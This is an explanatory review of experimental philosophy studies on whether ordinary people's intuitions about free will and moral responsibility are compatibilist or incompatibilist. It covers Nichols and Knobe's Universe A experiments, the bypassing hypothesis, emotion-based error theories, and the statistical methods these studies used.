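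A compatibilist could reply that people learn what responsibility is from actual human beings. If scientists discovered that the liquid in our rivers had a different chemical composition than we thought, we would still call it water. Similarly, if they discovered that human decisions had always been determined, we might conclude that responsible people can be determined. Someone who thinks that actual decisions are undetermined may still judge that people in an imagined world where decisions are determined lack the responsibility we have. On this account, people would give up the incompatibilist answer if they came to believe that their own decisions are determined. Roskies and Nichols conclude that we take people in the actual world to be responsible whether or not determinism is true.

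### One option at every moment

In the stories about Jeremy and Jill, readers had to work out what determinism implies about the agent's options. Nadelhoffer and colleagues thought that earlier stories had played down these implications, so they wrote new ones that state them explicitly. They predicted that most people would give incompatibilist answers once they saw that an agent in a deterministic world has only the conditional ability to do otherwise.

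In one story, Jim lives in a "causally closed" universe that moves like a train along its tracks. Only one choice is ever open to him, and for him to have acted differently, some earlier event that led to his decision would have had to be different. In the comparison story, his universe is open, "like a garden of forking paths", and he could have acted differently even if everything beforehand had been exactly the same. In both stories, Jim decides to take his dog for a walk. Some participants read versions with "you" in place of "Jim".

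In the second of the three studies, participants were also told that Jim's choices are nothing more than mechanical events in his brain. The third replaced the walk with the murder of a stranger. In each study, about 250 Americans recruited online rated four statements about free will and two about responsibility from 1 to 7. The table shows the results for the closed universe. In the open universe, about 90% agreed that the agent had free will, and about 90% agreed that the agent was responsible.

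| Story in the closed universe | Average for free will | Average for responsibility | Denied / affirmed free will | Denied / affirmed responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking the dog | 3.04 | 3.72 | 65% / 22% | 44% / 37% |
| Walking the dog, with brain events | 3.02 | 3.75 | 66% / 25% | 45% / 38% |
| Murder, with brain events | 3.10 | 4.10 | 65% / 24% | 39% / 46% |

About two thirds of participants denied free will in every study. The stories were about one agent's act, so people give incompatibilist answers to concrete questions as well as abstract ones. The results for responsibility are much weaker. No study found a majority who denied it, and in the murder study more people affirmed it than denied it. The average responsibility rating was 4.60 when the murderer was Jim and 3.58 when participants imagined themselves as the murderer.

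Nadelhoffer and colleagues excluded participants who failed at least two of three comprehension checks, but the results were similar when everyone was included. They expected compatibilists to object to the wording, especially the train and the statement that everything in Jim's life is "in the cards". They reply that these expressions describe what follows from determinism once the past and the laws are fixed. The story also says that Jim could have acted differently if something earlier had been different, which would be false if he were fated to act as he did.

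This is a good reply to the charge that the story describes fatalism, although readers may still have taken phrases such as "in the cards" to mean fate. A more serious problem is that the two universes differ in more than determinism. Jim is "the only deciding factor" in what he does in the open universe but not in the closed one. Openness alone would not make him the only deciding factor, because a universe could be open due to chance events he doesn't control. One of the free will statements also says that Jim is in "complete control" of his choices, which many compatibilists would not claim even for ordinary people.

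The results also conflict with those for Jeremy. Most people said he acted freely when he went jogging, which is as harmless as walking a dog. The most obvious difference between the stories is how they describe determinism, with Jeremy's emphasising prediction and Jim's emphasising the lack of open options.

Other evidence about the two abilities is mixed. In 2004 Nahmias and colleagues asked people what they have in mind when they think "I could have chosen otherwise" after a difficult decision. Of those asked, 62% chose the conditional ability and 35% chose the unconditional ability. But Oisín Deery, Matthew Bedke and Shaun Nichols found in three studies published in 2013 that most people experience themselves as having the unconditional ability and judge it inconsistent with determinism.

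### Varying determinism and control separately

An agent whose actions are determined may seem unfree because she has no other option, or because readers think she doesn't control what she does. May (2014) tried to separate these possibilities in *On the Very Concept of Free Will*. In May's terms, an agent has "liberty" when she has at least two genuine options, and "ensurance" when her action depends in an appropriate way on her mental states and her environment. Incompatibilists tend to emphasise liberty, and compatibilists ensurance.

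May adapted the story of Jill's theft in the repeating universe. In half the versions, everything must happen the same way each time, and in the other half some things may happen differently. May also varied whether Jill deliberates and decides to steal or brainwashing gives her a powerful urge to do it. The 226 participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that she stole the necklace freely. The table gives the share who agreed, with average ratings in brackets.

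| | Jill deliberates | Jill has been brainwashed |
|---|---|---|
| Some things may happen differently | 96% (6.60) | 39% (3.98) |
| Everything must happen the same way | 49% (4.67) | 30% (3.17) |

In a story about Jill, who deliberates before deciding, the share of participants who called her free fell by almost half when her decision was determined. This supports incompatibilists, because the story leaves her ordinary powers of decision in place. But about half the participants still called her free, and the average rating stayed above the midpoint of the scale. Brainwashing had an even larger effect than determinism, so people clearly care about control as well.

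May repeated the experiment with "will" in place of "must", in case "must" had led readers to think that Jill would steal no matter what she decided. When she deliberated, determinism lowered the average from 6.48 to 4.98, a somewhat smaller drop than before. May concludes that options and control both count towards free action, and that perhaps neither is strictly necessary.

Brainwashing complicates the comparison because it involves outside interference. Shepherd (2017), in *The Folk Psychological Roots of Free Will*, avoided this with a story about Mr. Q, who struggles not to shout obscenities when he is angry. His boss provokes him, and he will lose his job if he swears. In some versions his impulse control works and he says nothing, and in others it fails and he swears. Shepherd also varied whether the universe is determined and whether the impulse control is conscious, which made eight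 versions. The 456 participants rated whether Mr. Q acted of his own free will.

All three factors affected the answers, and determinism had the largest effect. When Mr. Q consciously restrained himself, the average fell from 5.51 in the undetermined universe to 4.61 in the determined one. In the other three determined versions, the average was below the midpoint. When participants chose which factors had mattered to their answers, between 65% and 84% of those who read a determined version cited the kind of universe Mr. Q lives in, compared with 38% to 48% of those who read an undetermined one.

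Shepherd argues that the results favour folk incompatibilism over folk compatibilism. Libertarians think that free action requires control as well as indeterminism, so they too would expect people to call Mr. Q less free when his control fails. The effect of control therefore fits both views, and the effect of determinism favours incompatibilism.

This argument is persuasive against a compatibilist who says that determinism makes no difference to ordinary people. It is less persuasive as evidence that ordinary people think determinism rules out free will, since the average rating was still slightly above the midpoint when Mr. Q's actions were determined but he consciously controlled himself. The story may also have exaggerated the effect of determinism, because participants read that the initial conditions and laws of the universe "might be relevant" before answering. The effect of control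 is also hard to interpret, because Mr. Q keeps quiet whenever his control works and swears whenever it fails, so participants may have been reacting partly to what he did.

### Whether the abstract answer is better evidence

The two majority answers in the Universe A experiment contradict each other, because Bill lives in Universe A and cannot be fully responsible if nobody there can be. The contradiction alone does not show which answer is wrong, so anyone who argues that ordinary people are incompatibilists needs a reason to trust the general answer over the one about Bill.

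They can say that it answers the philosophical question directly. Someone who reads about Bill may judge him by his motive and careful planning without considering what kind of universe he lives in. Nichols and Knobe describe an extreme form of this possibility, in which people judge individuals through a fast, automatic mental process that has no access to their beliefs about determinism. The judgment about Bill would then resemble an optical illusion in which two lines look unequal even to someone who has measured them and found them equal, and it would be little evidence about whether determinism and responsibility are compatible.

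Compatibilists answer that people often understand a practice better than they can describe it. Native speakers can usually tell whether a sentence is grammatical, but many would give wrong answers to general questions about syntax, so linguists studying the rules they follow pay more attention to their judgments about sentences. Similarly, people may show their grasp of responsibility when they judge particular people, but misdescribe it when a survey asks for a general principle. P. F. Strawson held a similar view, arguing in 1962 that we should understand responsibility through attitudes such as blame, remorse and gratitude, and the part they play in ordinary life. If beliefs about determinism do not affect these attitudes, ordinary people are roughly as Dennett described them.

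Nichols and Knobe themselves raise the comparison with syntax but doubt that it applies to responsibility. They add that people might be correctly applying their own standards while those standards are wrong, as many psychologists think happens when people misjudge probabilities. This is a possible objection to compatibilism as a philosophical theory, but it does not support natural incompatibilism, because it allows that people's own standards are compatibilist.

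Jim's walk in the park is a greater problem for the comparison. If judgments about individuals showed that people understand freedom as compatibilists do, most people should have called Jim free, as they did Jeremy, but most did not. A compatibilist would have to show that something in the description of the closed universe misled them.

Speakers tend to give up a supposed rule of grammar when someone shows them a good sentence that breaks it. In a pilot study with 19 people, Nichols and Knobe tested whether a specific case would similarly lead people to give up a general claim about responsibility. Participants answered both the abstract question and the question about Bill, who lives in Universe A. They then read that the usual answers were inconsistent and chose which to keep. Ten kept the claim that nobody in Universe A can be responsible, and nine kept the judgment that Bill is.

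## Whether emotion and the wish to blame produce compatibilist answers

Someone who calls a murderer responsible in a determined world may be applying their ordinary standards of responsibility, or anger at the crime may be stopping them from doing so. Nichols and Knobe suggested that anger explains many compatibilist answers. Clark, Winegard and Baumeister (2019), in *Forget the Folk*, argued instead that people adjust their answers because they want to preserve moral responsibility. Both proposals are error theories, which attribute a set of answers to a mistake or bias and so do not count them as evidence of people's real view.

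### Emotion as interference or as part of the judgment

On Nichols and Knobe's performance-error model, a horrifying crime keeps people from applying their incompatibilist theory of responsibility. "Error" here refers only to a fault in the psychological process, so the resulting judgment that the murderer is responsible could still be true.

Emotion can affect judgments of responsibility. In a 1998 experiment by Lerner and colleagues that Nichols and Knobe cite, participants watched a film clip of either a bully beating up a teenager or abstract figures, then judged cases of negligence in what they believed was a separate experiment. Those who had watched the bully held the negligent people more responsible. This was a bias, because the bully had nothing to do with the negligence.

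Results for disgust are weaker. *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, a meta-analysis of 50 experimental results, found that disgust from an irrelevant source made moral judgments more severe by only 0.11 standard deviations. The effect disappeared after a correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results. Anger may work differently, but irrelevant emotions do not generally seem to distort moral judgment much.

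Anger at a murderer is more relevant, since his crime is what people are judging. According to the affective competence model, people ordinarily rely on such reactions to recognise that somebody is responsible. Some people whose psychological illnesses impair their emotions give bizarre answers to moral questions, which supports the model. If the model is correct, people use their moral competence when they judge the murderer, but answer the abstract question with a theory that they seldom use.

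Nichols and Knobe also describe a hybrid of the two models. Suppose you are judging whether some poems are moving, and your best friend wrote one of them. Your feelings about the poems are part of judging them well, but your feelings about your friend may distort your judgment. Similarly, emotion could be necessary for judging responsibility and still cause mistakes when a crime is shocking. Nichols and Knobe find this plausible, so they do not need to claim that people judge best when they feel nothing.

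### The rapist and the tax cheat

The story about Bill, who kills his family, provokes emotion and describes a particular person, while the abstract question does neither. To separate these factors, Nichols and Knobe compared two stories about individuals. In one, Bill "stalks and rapes a stranger", and in the other, Mark "arranges to cheat on his taxes". Each has done the same thing many times before. Half the participants read that the man lives in the determined Universe A, and half that he lives in Universe B. The table gives the share who said it was possible for him to be fully morally responsible, as reported by Cova.

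| | Determined universe (A) | Undetermined universe (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Rapist (high emotion) | 64% | 95% |
| Tax cheat (low emotion) | 23% | 89% |

Determinism lowered the share of participants who held the man responsible by 31 percentage points for the rapist and by 66 for Mark, the tax cheat. The performance-error model explains this easily. People who feel little about tax fraud apply their incompatibilist theory and excuse Mark, while people who are horrified by the rape often fail to apply it. A defender of the affective competence model could say that tax fraud does not engage people's normal ability to judge responsibility. But almost everyone held Mark responsible in the undetermined universe, so it is hard to see why that ability would be missing in the determined one.

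However, the groups were small. Nichols and Knobe excluded the few students who thought our universe was like Universe A, which left 44 in the comparison between the two men in Universe A. If the groups were equal, the percentages correspond to 14 of 22 and 5 of 22. The 95% interval for the 41-point difference would then run from about 12 to 62 points, so the effect could be quite modest.

According to Cova and Kitano, the only direct replication of this result published by 2014 failed twice, with most participants giving incompatibilist answers about both men. This counts against the performance-error model, but it does not support natural compatibilism, since most participants excused even the rapist.

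Feltz and Cova's *Moral responsibility and free will* (2014) is a meta-analysis of 30 published and unpublished studies. In *Calling for unpublished studies about free will, moral responsibility, and affect*, Feltz had asked other researchers for experiments that described determinism, varied the emotion in the story, and asked about free will or responsibility. Including unpublished studies matters because researchers often don't publish failed experiments.

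Emotion had an effect, but it accounted for only about 1% of the variation in people's answers. When two groups answer yes or no, the share of variation that the difference between them explains is

φ² = χ²/N

where χ² is the standard test statistic and N is the number of participants. For the rapist and the tax cheat in Universe A, the original statistic gives 8.07/44, or about 18%. For the abstract question and the one-sentence story about Bill's murders, it gives 6.03/41, or about 15%. An effect of 1% would appear if 55% of one group and 45% of the other said yes. Emotion is therefore much too weak to explain most of the contrast between abstract and concrete questions.

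In the early surveys, most people also gave compatibilist answers when there was nothing to be angry about, saying that Jeremy acted freely when he went jogging or saved a child. Cova and Kitano consider the possible reply that Jeremy's story takes place in our own world, where people are more willing to hold agents responsible. This could reconcile the answers about jogging with the performance-error model, but it does not explain the failed replications.

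If emotion does not explain the contrast, how abstractly people think about a case might. Cova and Kitano describe a 2011 experiment in which Weigel asked 142 people to imagine hearing a lecture about determinism and Bill's murders. Those who imagined hearing it in a few years were more likely than those who imagined hearing it in a few days to deny that Bill decided freely. The crime was the same in both conditions, and psychologists have found that people think more abstractly about distant events. Distance might also have weakened people's emotions, so the experiment does not completely separate the two explanations.

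### Patients with weakened emotions

In 2012, Cova, Bertoux and colleagues, in *Judgments about moral responsibility and determinism*, tested the performance-error model on people with the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia, a degenerative brain disease that weakens emotional reactions. If compatibilist answers come from emotion, these patients should give fewer of them. The researchers presented the stories about Jeremy robbing a bank and Bill killing his family to 12 patients and, for comparison, to 10 healthy people and 10 people with Alzheimer's disease.

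The study also tested a different role for emotion, proposed by Nahmias and Dylan Murray. On their account, most people are compatibilists, but the description of Universe A misleads many into thinking that it involves bypassing. Horror at Bill's crime may then make readers overlook this false implication. Their proposal predicts that patients will give fewer compatibilist answers about Bill but not about Jeremy, whereas the performance-error model predicts fewer about both.

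Both predictions failed. The patients answered much as the comparison groups did, and most gave compatibilist answers. Cova and colleagues concluded that researchers should abandon the performance-error model.

Their argument assumes that the patients felt less than other people would when they read about the murders. A study described in the 2026 systematic review *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases* gives some independent support for this. It included 26 people with frontotemporal dementia, 26 with Alzheimer's disease and 26 healthy people. All three groups still knew moral norms, but those with frontotemporal dementia had particular difficulty with rapid, emotional moral judgments.

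Cova and colleagues tested only 12 patients, so they could have missed a moderate effect of emotion. But the performance-error model implies that people are incompatibilists when emotion does not interfere, so most patients should have denied responsibility, and most did not. This result weakens the model considerably but does not quite refute it, because a defender could reply that the patients still had some emotional reaction, or that they relied on a memorised rule that murderers are guilty and ignored the determinism in the story.

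### Whether a strong reaction is an error

Even if emotion did produce the answers about the rapist, they would not necessarily be mistaken. The philosopher Scott Kimbrough argues that bias depends on how an emotion affects a judgment, and that the emotion's strength is not evidence of bias. A parent who believes his child is innocent despite strong evidence of guilt is probably letting love interfere. But a reader who weeps at a sad poem and calls it moving has not made an error, however strong the feeling. Bill is an imaginary stranger to the participants, so the usual sources of partiality are absent.

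Kimbrough also points out that Nichols and Knobe did not measure anyone's emotions. They assumed that the story about rape would provoke a strong reaction because rape is a serious crime. Kimbrough doubts that survey questions about hypothetical people provoke strong feelings, and suggests that researchers could check by recording heart rates or facial expressions.

People might instead judge the two men differently because of how excuses normally work. Kimbrough borrows an example from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who observed that we may excuse someone for accidentally treading on a snail but not on a baby. People may similarly accept "it had to happen" as an excuse for tax fraud but not for rape. Their judgments would then differ because the offences differ in seriousness, and neither would be an error.

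This is a good objection to the performance-error model but a weak defence of natural compatibilism. If people accept determinism as an excuse for minor wrongs, they think it can sometimes remove responsibility, which compatibilists deny.

Kimbrough's objection to the choice of tax fraud is less convincing. Children as young as three distinguish moral rules from conventional rules, which an authority can change. They think wearing pyjamas to school would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but hitting other children would still be wrong. A government could likewise abolish a tax, so Mark may have broken only a conventional rule. But 89% of participants said Mark could be fully morally responsible in Universe B, so they seem to have treated his fraud as a moral matter. Kimbrough accepts that a small theft or a broken promise might produce the same result.

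Kimbrough adds that Nichols and Knobe examined the source of the compatibilist answers but not that of the incompatibilist ones. People who answer the abstract question may think of typical cases of constraint, such as coercion, and generalise from them too quickly. A student who defines a chair as a piece of furniture that you sit on has not committed himself to calling a sofa a chair. Similarly, someone who says that nobody can be responsible in Universe A may have generalised carelessly. This would explain why people fail to apply that claim to Bill, but Kimbrough offers no direct evidence that they reason this way.

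### The wish to preserve responsibility

Clark and colleagues do not think the meta-analysis rules out motivated answers. The low-emotion stories in the later studies usually described wrongdoing too, though it was milder. Readers may have wanted to hold the wrongdoer responsible in both versions, in which case comparing the two would not reveal this motive.

The proposal builds on *Free to Punish*, a 2014 paper in which Clark and five co-authors argued that people believe in free will partly because they want to punish wrongdoers. The paper's evidence is disputed. Monroe and Ysidron (2019) ran three replications and a new experiment testing whether people attribute more free will to any behavior that departs from a norm, even if it is good or merely strange. FORRT's entry on the paper lists the replication results as mixed, though they did confirm that people attribute more free will to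 someone who behaves immorally than to someone who does something neutral.

*Motivated Free Will Belief* (2021) answers the challenge with 14 new studies of 4,014 people. The results consistently supported the motivated account, although the paper calls the evidence as a whole "not dispositive". Blame may not be the only motive. According to *Are Morally Good Actions Ever Free?*, people also attribute more free will to good acts than to neutral ones, partly because they want to reward the good acts. But a person could believe in free will for such reasons and still think that determinism would rule it out. *Forget the Folk* therefore examines judgments of compatibility, mostly among American undergraduates.

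In the first study, 106 students read that people have free will and can deserve praise and blame. Some then read an argument that our universe is deterministic, and others read an argument that it is not. Clark and colleagues asked whether all behaviour could be the inevitable consequence of prior causes if people have free will. Of those who read the argument for determinism, 44% said yes, compared with 21% of those who read the argument against it. The researchers suggest that the first group felt a threat to responsibility and became compatibilists to remove that threat.

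Another possible explanation is that determinism seemed less threatening to the students who read the determinist argument because they had learned that different past events would have led to different thoughts and therefore to different decisions. The argument may also have persuaded them that determinism and free will are compatible, as Clark and colleagues acknowledge. Only 41% of this group passed a check on whether the same events would always produce the same decision, so it is unclear how many had determinism in mind.

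The second study varied the motive more directly. The researchers told some of the 370 students that scientists had discovered that behaviour is not fully predictable and people can choose among alternatives. They told the rest that scientists had discovered that behaviour is an inevitable result of prior causes but people can still act on their own thoughts and desires. The students then judged whether it makes sense to hold people responsible in general, to blame a man who murdered his wife, or to praise a man who gave 90% of his salary to a children's cancer centre. The table gives the share who said yes.

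| | People in general | Murderer | Donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour is inevitable | 34% | 42% | 55% |
| People can choose among alternatives | 71% | 86% | 79% |

Clark and colleagues predicted that the particular acts would matter mainly when behaviour was inevitable, because responsibility would need protecting only then. But the acts mattered about equally whether or not behaviour was inevitable. When it was inevitable, people were also more willing to praise the donor than to blame the murderer, which fits a general wish to preserve responsibility better than a wish to punish. However, asking about a particular act rather than people in general also makes the question more concrete, which could have raised the figures without any motive.

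In the third study, 356 students read an argument for determinism and one for free will, in varying order, and judged whether the second view could be true if the first was. The order should not matter to a consistent person, since compatibility holds in both directions. The researchers expected people who read about determinism first to be more compatibilist, because they would need to preserve free will, especially if the arguments mentioned a robbery.

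The result was the opposite. When the arguments mentioned a robbery, 21% of those who read about determinism first gave the compatibilist answer, compared with 42% of those who read about free will first. When they mentioned a man having pasta for dinner, the figures were 33% and 34%. Averaged over the two orders, wrongdoing did not make people more compatibilist. A replication with 192 students used only the robbery and found 21% and 27%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Clark and colleagues treat the original order effect as a sign that people do not judge compatibility rationally, but it is poor evidence for the proposed motive, which was expected to have the reverse effect.

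In the repetition, the researchers also asked students what had influenced their answers. Over 90% said that their beliefs in free will and responsibility had done so at least somewhat, even though they had been asked to consider only whether the arguments were logically compatible. Compatibilists rated the influence of these beliefs at about 5.6 on average, and incompatibilists at about 5.0. Incompatibilists reported more influence from their belief that determinism is false. If such influences are a reason to dismiss compatibilist answers, they are also a reason to dismiss many incompatibilist ones.

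Next, Clark and colleagues tried to remove the need for free will in holding people responsible. They asked 162 students whether people could have free will and be responsible in a determined world, then asked again after the students had read a passage. It argued that, whether or not people have free will, society should hold them responsible because punishment deters crime. The paper reports a slight, statistically non-significant fall in ratings for free will, but the averages it gives, 3.76 before the passage and 3.97 after, appear to be the wrong way round. Ratings for responsibility hardly changed.

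The last two studies did not ask about free will and determinism together. In one, 65% of 101 adults leaned towards saying that immaterial souls are compatible with scientific determinism, and people who believed more strongly in souls were more likely to say so. In the other, 201 adults read about the mental abilities of chimpanzees and other primates. One group read that if these animals have free will, then humans have the kind that makes them responsible. The other group read that if these animals have free will, then humans do not have that kind. On a scale from 0 to 100, average belief in primate free will was 69 in the first group and 57 in the second, while average belief in human free will was about 88 in both.

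People who are confident that humans have free will, and who accept that primate free will would rule out human free will, should conclude that primates probably lack it. This inference is valid given their beliefs and requires no bias, but Clark and colleagues call the answers about primates irrational because both groups read the same facts about the animals.

### Replies open to compatibilists

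The performance-error model supports natural incompatibilism. Clark and colleagues instead think that ordinary people have no stable and coherent view of free will. Their argument therefore threatens incompatibilists' appeals to common sense as much as compatibilists' appeals.

Compatibilist answers were in the minority in several of these studies, which may seem a more direct problem. When asked about people in general, only 34% said it makes sense to hold them responsible if behaviour is inevitable. But compatibilists can object to how the studies described determinism. The argument for determinism in the third study stated that nobody is ever capable of behaving differently, whereas many compatibilists think that people in a determined world still have the conditional ability to do so. Clark and colleagues acknowledge this objection but doubt that ordinary people understand the ability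 to do otherwise in this way.

People also sometimes decline to hold an agent responsible even when they have a reason to want to. Cova describes a study with James Andow in which a magic book contains everyone's future and forces them to follow it. The book makes John kill his wife against his will, and most participants denied that he was free or responsible. In Cova's experiment about the neuroscientist's aunt, the killer's average responsibility rating, on the scale from −3 to 3, was about 2 when the neuroscientist paid him to kill her and between −1 and −2 when the neuroscientist gave him an irresistible urge to do it. Participants in that experiment could blame the neuroscientist instead, but the story about the book has no other human culprit.

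These results show that the wish to blame does not override every excuse. An incompatibilist can reply that being forced to act against one's will is a much more obvious excuse than determinism, so the wish to blame might still lead people to disregard determinism. But compatibilists can explain the same pattern without assuming that people are biased, because they think compulsion is an excuse and determinism is not.

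Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) offer some support for this explanation. They propose that challenging people's general belief in free will has little or no effect on how they blame, because people judging a particular wrongdoer consider whether he chose to act as he did and do not consult that belief. If so, people who blame Bill in Universe A may be responding to his choice rather than protecting a belief in free will.

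## Whether people wrongly take determinism to cut the mind out of action

Compatibilists also have an error theory for the answers that seem to support incompatibilism. Eddy Nahmias and Dylan Murray's bypassing hypothesis is that most of these answers come from bypassing, the mistaken belief that if determinism is true, people's thoughts and wishes have no effect on what they do.

### Brains and minds on the planet Erta

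Nahmias suspected that incompatibilist philosophers often describe determinism in a way that wrongly suggests people's decisions have no effect on what they do. Carl Ginet, for example, wrote about amusement-park cars that follow a track but have a steering wheel, so that a child might think he was steering even though turning the wheel has no effect on where the car goes.

To test whether such suggestions affect ordinary people, Nahmias wrote two stories about Erta, a planet whose inhabitants look and behave much like us. In one, neuroscientists have discovered that chemical reactions and neural processes in the brain completely cause everything an Ertan decides and does. In the other, psychologists have discovered that the Ertan's thoughts, desires and plans are the complete cause. In both stories, these causes are themselves completely caused, in a chain that goes back to the Ertan's genes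 and environment or upbringing. The participants were students who had taken no college philosophy course, and each read one story.

| What causes the Ertans' actions | They can act of their own free will | They deserve credit or blame |
|---|---|---|
| Brain processes | 18% (4 of 22) | 19% (4 of 21) |
| Thoughts, desires and plans | 72% (18 of 25) | 77% (17 of 22) |

The groups were small, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% intervals for the free will answers are about 7% to 39% for the brain story and 52% to 86% for the psychological story. The table leaves out students who failed a check on whether they understood that the causation was complete. About a third of those who read the brain story failed it, and three quarters of these called the Ertans free. Including them would raise the brain story's figure from 18% to roughly 37%, still far below the figure for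 the psychological story.

The Ertans' actions have complete causes in both stories, so determinism alone cannot explain the difference. Nahmias concluded that most people do not mind if their own thoughts determine what they do, but fear a mechanical description that seems to leave their thoughts out. He acknowledged that a libertarian could argue instead that the brain story makes people take determinism seriously, while the psychological story lets them assume that Ertans freely choose their thoughts and desires. Nahmias suggested testing a deterministic and an indeterministic version of the brain story. If people called the agents unfree in both, the mechanical description would be the likely reason.

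Björnsson's *Incompatibilism and “Bypassed” Agency* describes a 2007 study by Nahmias, Coates and Kvaran that found the same contrast between psychological and neurological descriptions. Neither study asked participants whether they thought the agents' mental states had any effect, so bypassing was still only a guess about what participants were thinking.

### Seven statements and two scores

Nahmias and Murray (2011), in *Experimental Philosophy on Free Will*, asked participants directly about bypassing. Each participant read one of four stories. Two came from Nichols and Knobe. One of these described Universe A abstractly, and the other was about Bill, who kills his family there. The remaining two described Universe C, which repeats itself exactly, and used either Jill's theft as the example or a general statement about people's decisions. Participants then rated seven statements from 1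 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). The table paraphrases the abstract versions and adds the answers of an invented respondent.

| Statement about Universe A | Invented answer |
|---|---|
| A person can be fully morally responsible | 2 (disagree) |
| A person can have free will | 2 (disagree) |
| People deserve blame for the bad things they do | 3 (somewhat disagree) |
| People's decisions have no effect on what they end up doing | 5 (agree) |
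| What people want has no effect on it | 4 (somewhat agree) |
| What people believe has no effect on it | 4 (somewhat agree) |
| People have no control over what they do | 5 (agree) |

The responsibility score is the average of the first three answers, here (2 + 2 + 3)/3 = 2.33. The bypassing score is the average of the other four, here (5 + 4 + 4 + 5)/4 = 4.5. Nahmias and Murray counted a responsibility score below 3.5, the middle of the scale, as an incompatibilist answer. They took a bypassing score above 3.5 to mean that the participant had confused determinism with bypassing. They would therefore say this participant only appears to be an incompatibilist.

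The statement about control weakens this method. Philosophers disagree about whether determinism takes away control, so a person may agree with the statement without misunderstanding anything. Suppose someone somewhat disagrees that decisions, wants and beliefs have no effect but strongly agrees that people have no control. Their bypassing score is (3 + 3 + 3 + 6)/4 = 3.75, which counts as confusion even though they rejected all three statements about mental states.

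Participants gave more incompatibilist answers and had higher bypassing scores on the abstract questions than on those about Bill and Jill. Among about 250 participants, the correlation between bypassing scores and compatibilist answers was −0.73, so either could statistically account for just over half the variation in the other.

Bypassing could also explain the abstract-concrete contrast without appealing to emotion. In the concrete case, Bill kills his family because he wants to be with his secretary. A reader who knows this is less likely to think that Bill's desires have no effect on what he does.

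### How mediation works

Abstract Universe A produced lower responsibility scores than abstract Universe C. Nahmias and Murray used mediation analysis to test whether bypassing accounted for this difference. Let X be 0 for people who read about Universe C and 1 for people who read about Universe A. Let M be their bypassing score and Y their responsibility score. The analysis fits three equations to the data:

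Y = i₁ + cX + error

M = i₂ + aX + error

Y = i₃ + c′X + bM + error

The i terms are constants. The total effect, c, is the difference in responsibility between the two stories, and a is the difference in bypassing. The third equation compares people who read the same story, and b is the change in responsibility that goes with one extra point of bypassing. The direct effect, c′, is the part of the difference between the stories that bypassing does not account for. The total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects:

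c = c′ + ab

Suppose Universe A lowers responsibility ratings by 1.2 points and raises bypassing ratings by 1.5 points. If each extra point of bypassing goes with a fall of 0.8 in responsibility, the indirect effect is 1.5 × (−0.8) = −1.2. This equals the total effect, so the direct effect is zero, which statisticians call full mediation. If each extra point went with a fall of only 0.4, the indirect effect would be −0.6, and the other half of the total effect would be direct.

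According to Cova, Nahmias and Murray found full mediation. We would expect this if the description of Universe A makes people think of bypassing and they deny responsibility for that reason. But the researchers only assigned participants to different stories; they didn't control whether participants thought of bypassing. Their equations can't show that bypassing affects judgments of responsibility, because that effect is built into them as an assumption.

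### Which judgment comes first

Rose and Nichols question this assumption in *The Lesson of Bypassing* by pointing out that wet roads are good evidence of rain but do not cause it. Similarly, people might deny free will first and agree with the bypassing statements as a result. Murray and Nahmias tested this reverse order on their own data and found mediation there too, so their original analysis could not show which order was correct.

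Rose and Nichols ran a new study with 60 participants. Everyone read the descriptions of the deterministic Universe A and the indeterministic Universe B, and then rated the seven statements about one of them. Rose and Nichols compared two causal chains:

- Bypassing model: determinism → bypassing → denial of free will and responsibility
- Incompatibilist model: determinism → denial of free will and responsibility → bypassing

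They used structural equation modelling, which works out what correlations a proposed set of causes would produce and compares them with the correlations in the data. Write D for which universe a person was asked about, B for the bypassing score and F for the combined free will and responsibility score. In a simple chain of linear effects, the correlation between the two ends is the product of the correlations along the way. The bypassing model therefore requires

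r(D,F) = r(D,B) × r(B,F)

whereas the incompatibilist model requires

r(D,B) = r(D,F) × r(F,B)

The data fitted the incompatibilist model well (χ² = 0.90, p = 0.34) and the bypassing model badly (χ² = 10.31, p = 0.001). A low p-value counts against a model here, because it means the data would be surprising if the model were true. When Rose and Nichols separated free will from responsibility, the best model was one in which determinism led people to deny free will, and denying free will led them both to deny responsibility and to agree with the bypassing statements.

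This is evidence against bypassing as the whole explanation, but weaker evidence against it as part of the explanation. A model in which determinism lowers responsibility both directly and through bypassing could reproduce any set of correlations among the three variables. But it would match Rose and Nichols's simpler pattern only if its effects happened to balance, which gives their model an advantage. Their test also does not account for unmeasured factors that might affect both scores.

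Rose and Nichols try to explain why denying free will would lead someone to say that beliefs have no effect on actions. They suggest that many people think determinism would leave no real decisions. Random processes have no effect on behaviour in a determined universe, because none exist there. Similarly, someone who thinks that nobody makes decisions in such a universe might agree that decisions have no effect, because there are none.

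To test this, Rose and Nichols described a determined universe in which John decides to have French fries, John adds 39 and 6, or an earthquake makes a tree fall. They recruited 158 people and kept the 95 who passed two comprehension checks. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether the relevant cause has no effect and said whether the relevant event happens in that universe.

| Event | Agreement that its cause has no effect | Said the event does not happen |
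|---|---|---|
| Making a decision | 4.75 | 47% |
| Adding numbers | 3.50 | 12% |
| A tree falling | 2.00 | 0% |

Nearly half of those asked about decisions denied that people in the universe make any, and those who denied this agreed more with the bypassing statement. A later study of 103 people matched the stories more closely. In one, John looks at a menu and says "French fries", and in the other, Mark looks at two prices and gives their total. Participants rated, from 1 to 6, how much they agreed that John had made a decision and that Mark had added the prices. The averages were 4.07 for John and 4.69 for Mark. This confirms a difference between deciding and adding, but the average for John was above the midpoint. People apparently find it easier to reconcile decisions with determinism when they learn what somebody was choosing between.

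### Telling readers that the mind has an effect

If bypassing causes incompatibilist answers, removing it should make people more willing to hold agents responsible. In *Explaining Away Incompatibilist Intuitions*, Murray and Nahmias (2012) tried to remove it by adding an explanation to the stories that people's beliefs, desires and decisions do affect what they do. According to the explanation, earlier events completely cause these mental states, but the mental states are still part of the causal chains that lead to people's actions.

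Bypassing scores fell in the abstract cases, and responsibility scores rose. Inarimori and colleagues consider this inconsistent with Rose and Nichols's model, in which bypassing answers are a result of denying free will, not a cause of it. On that model, correcting the bypassing answers should not change judgments of free will.

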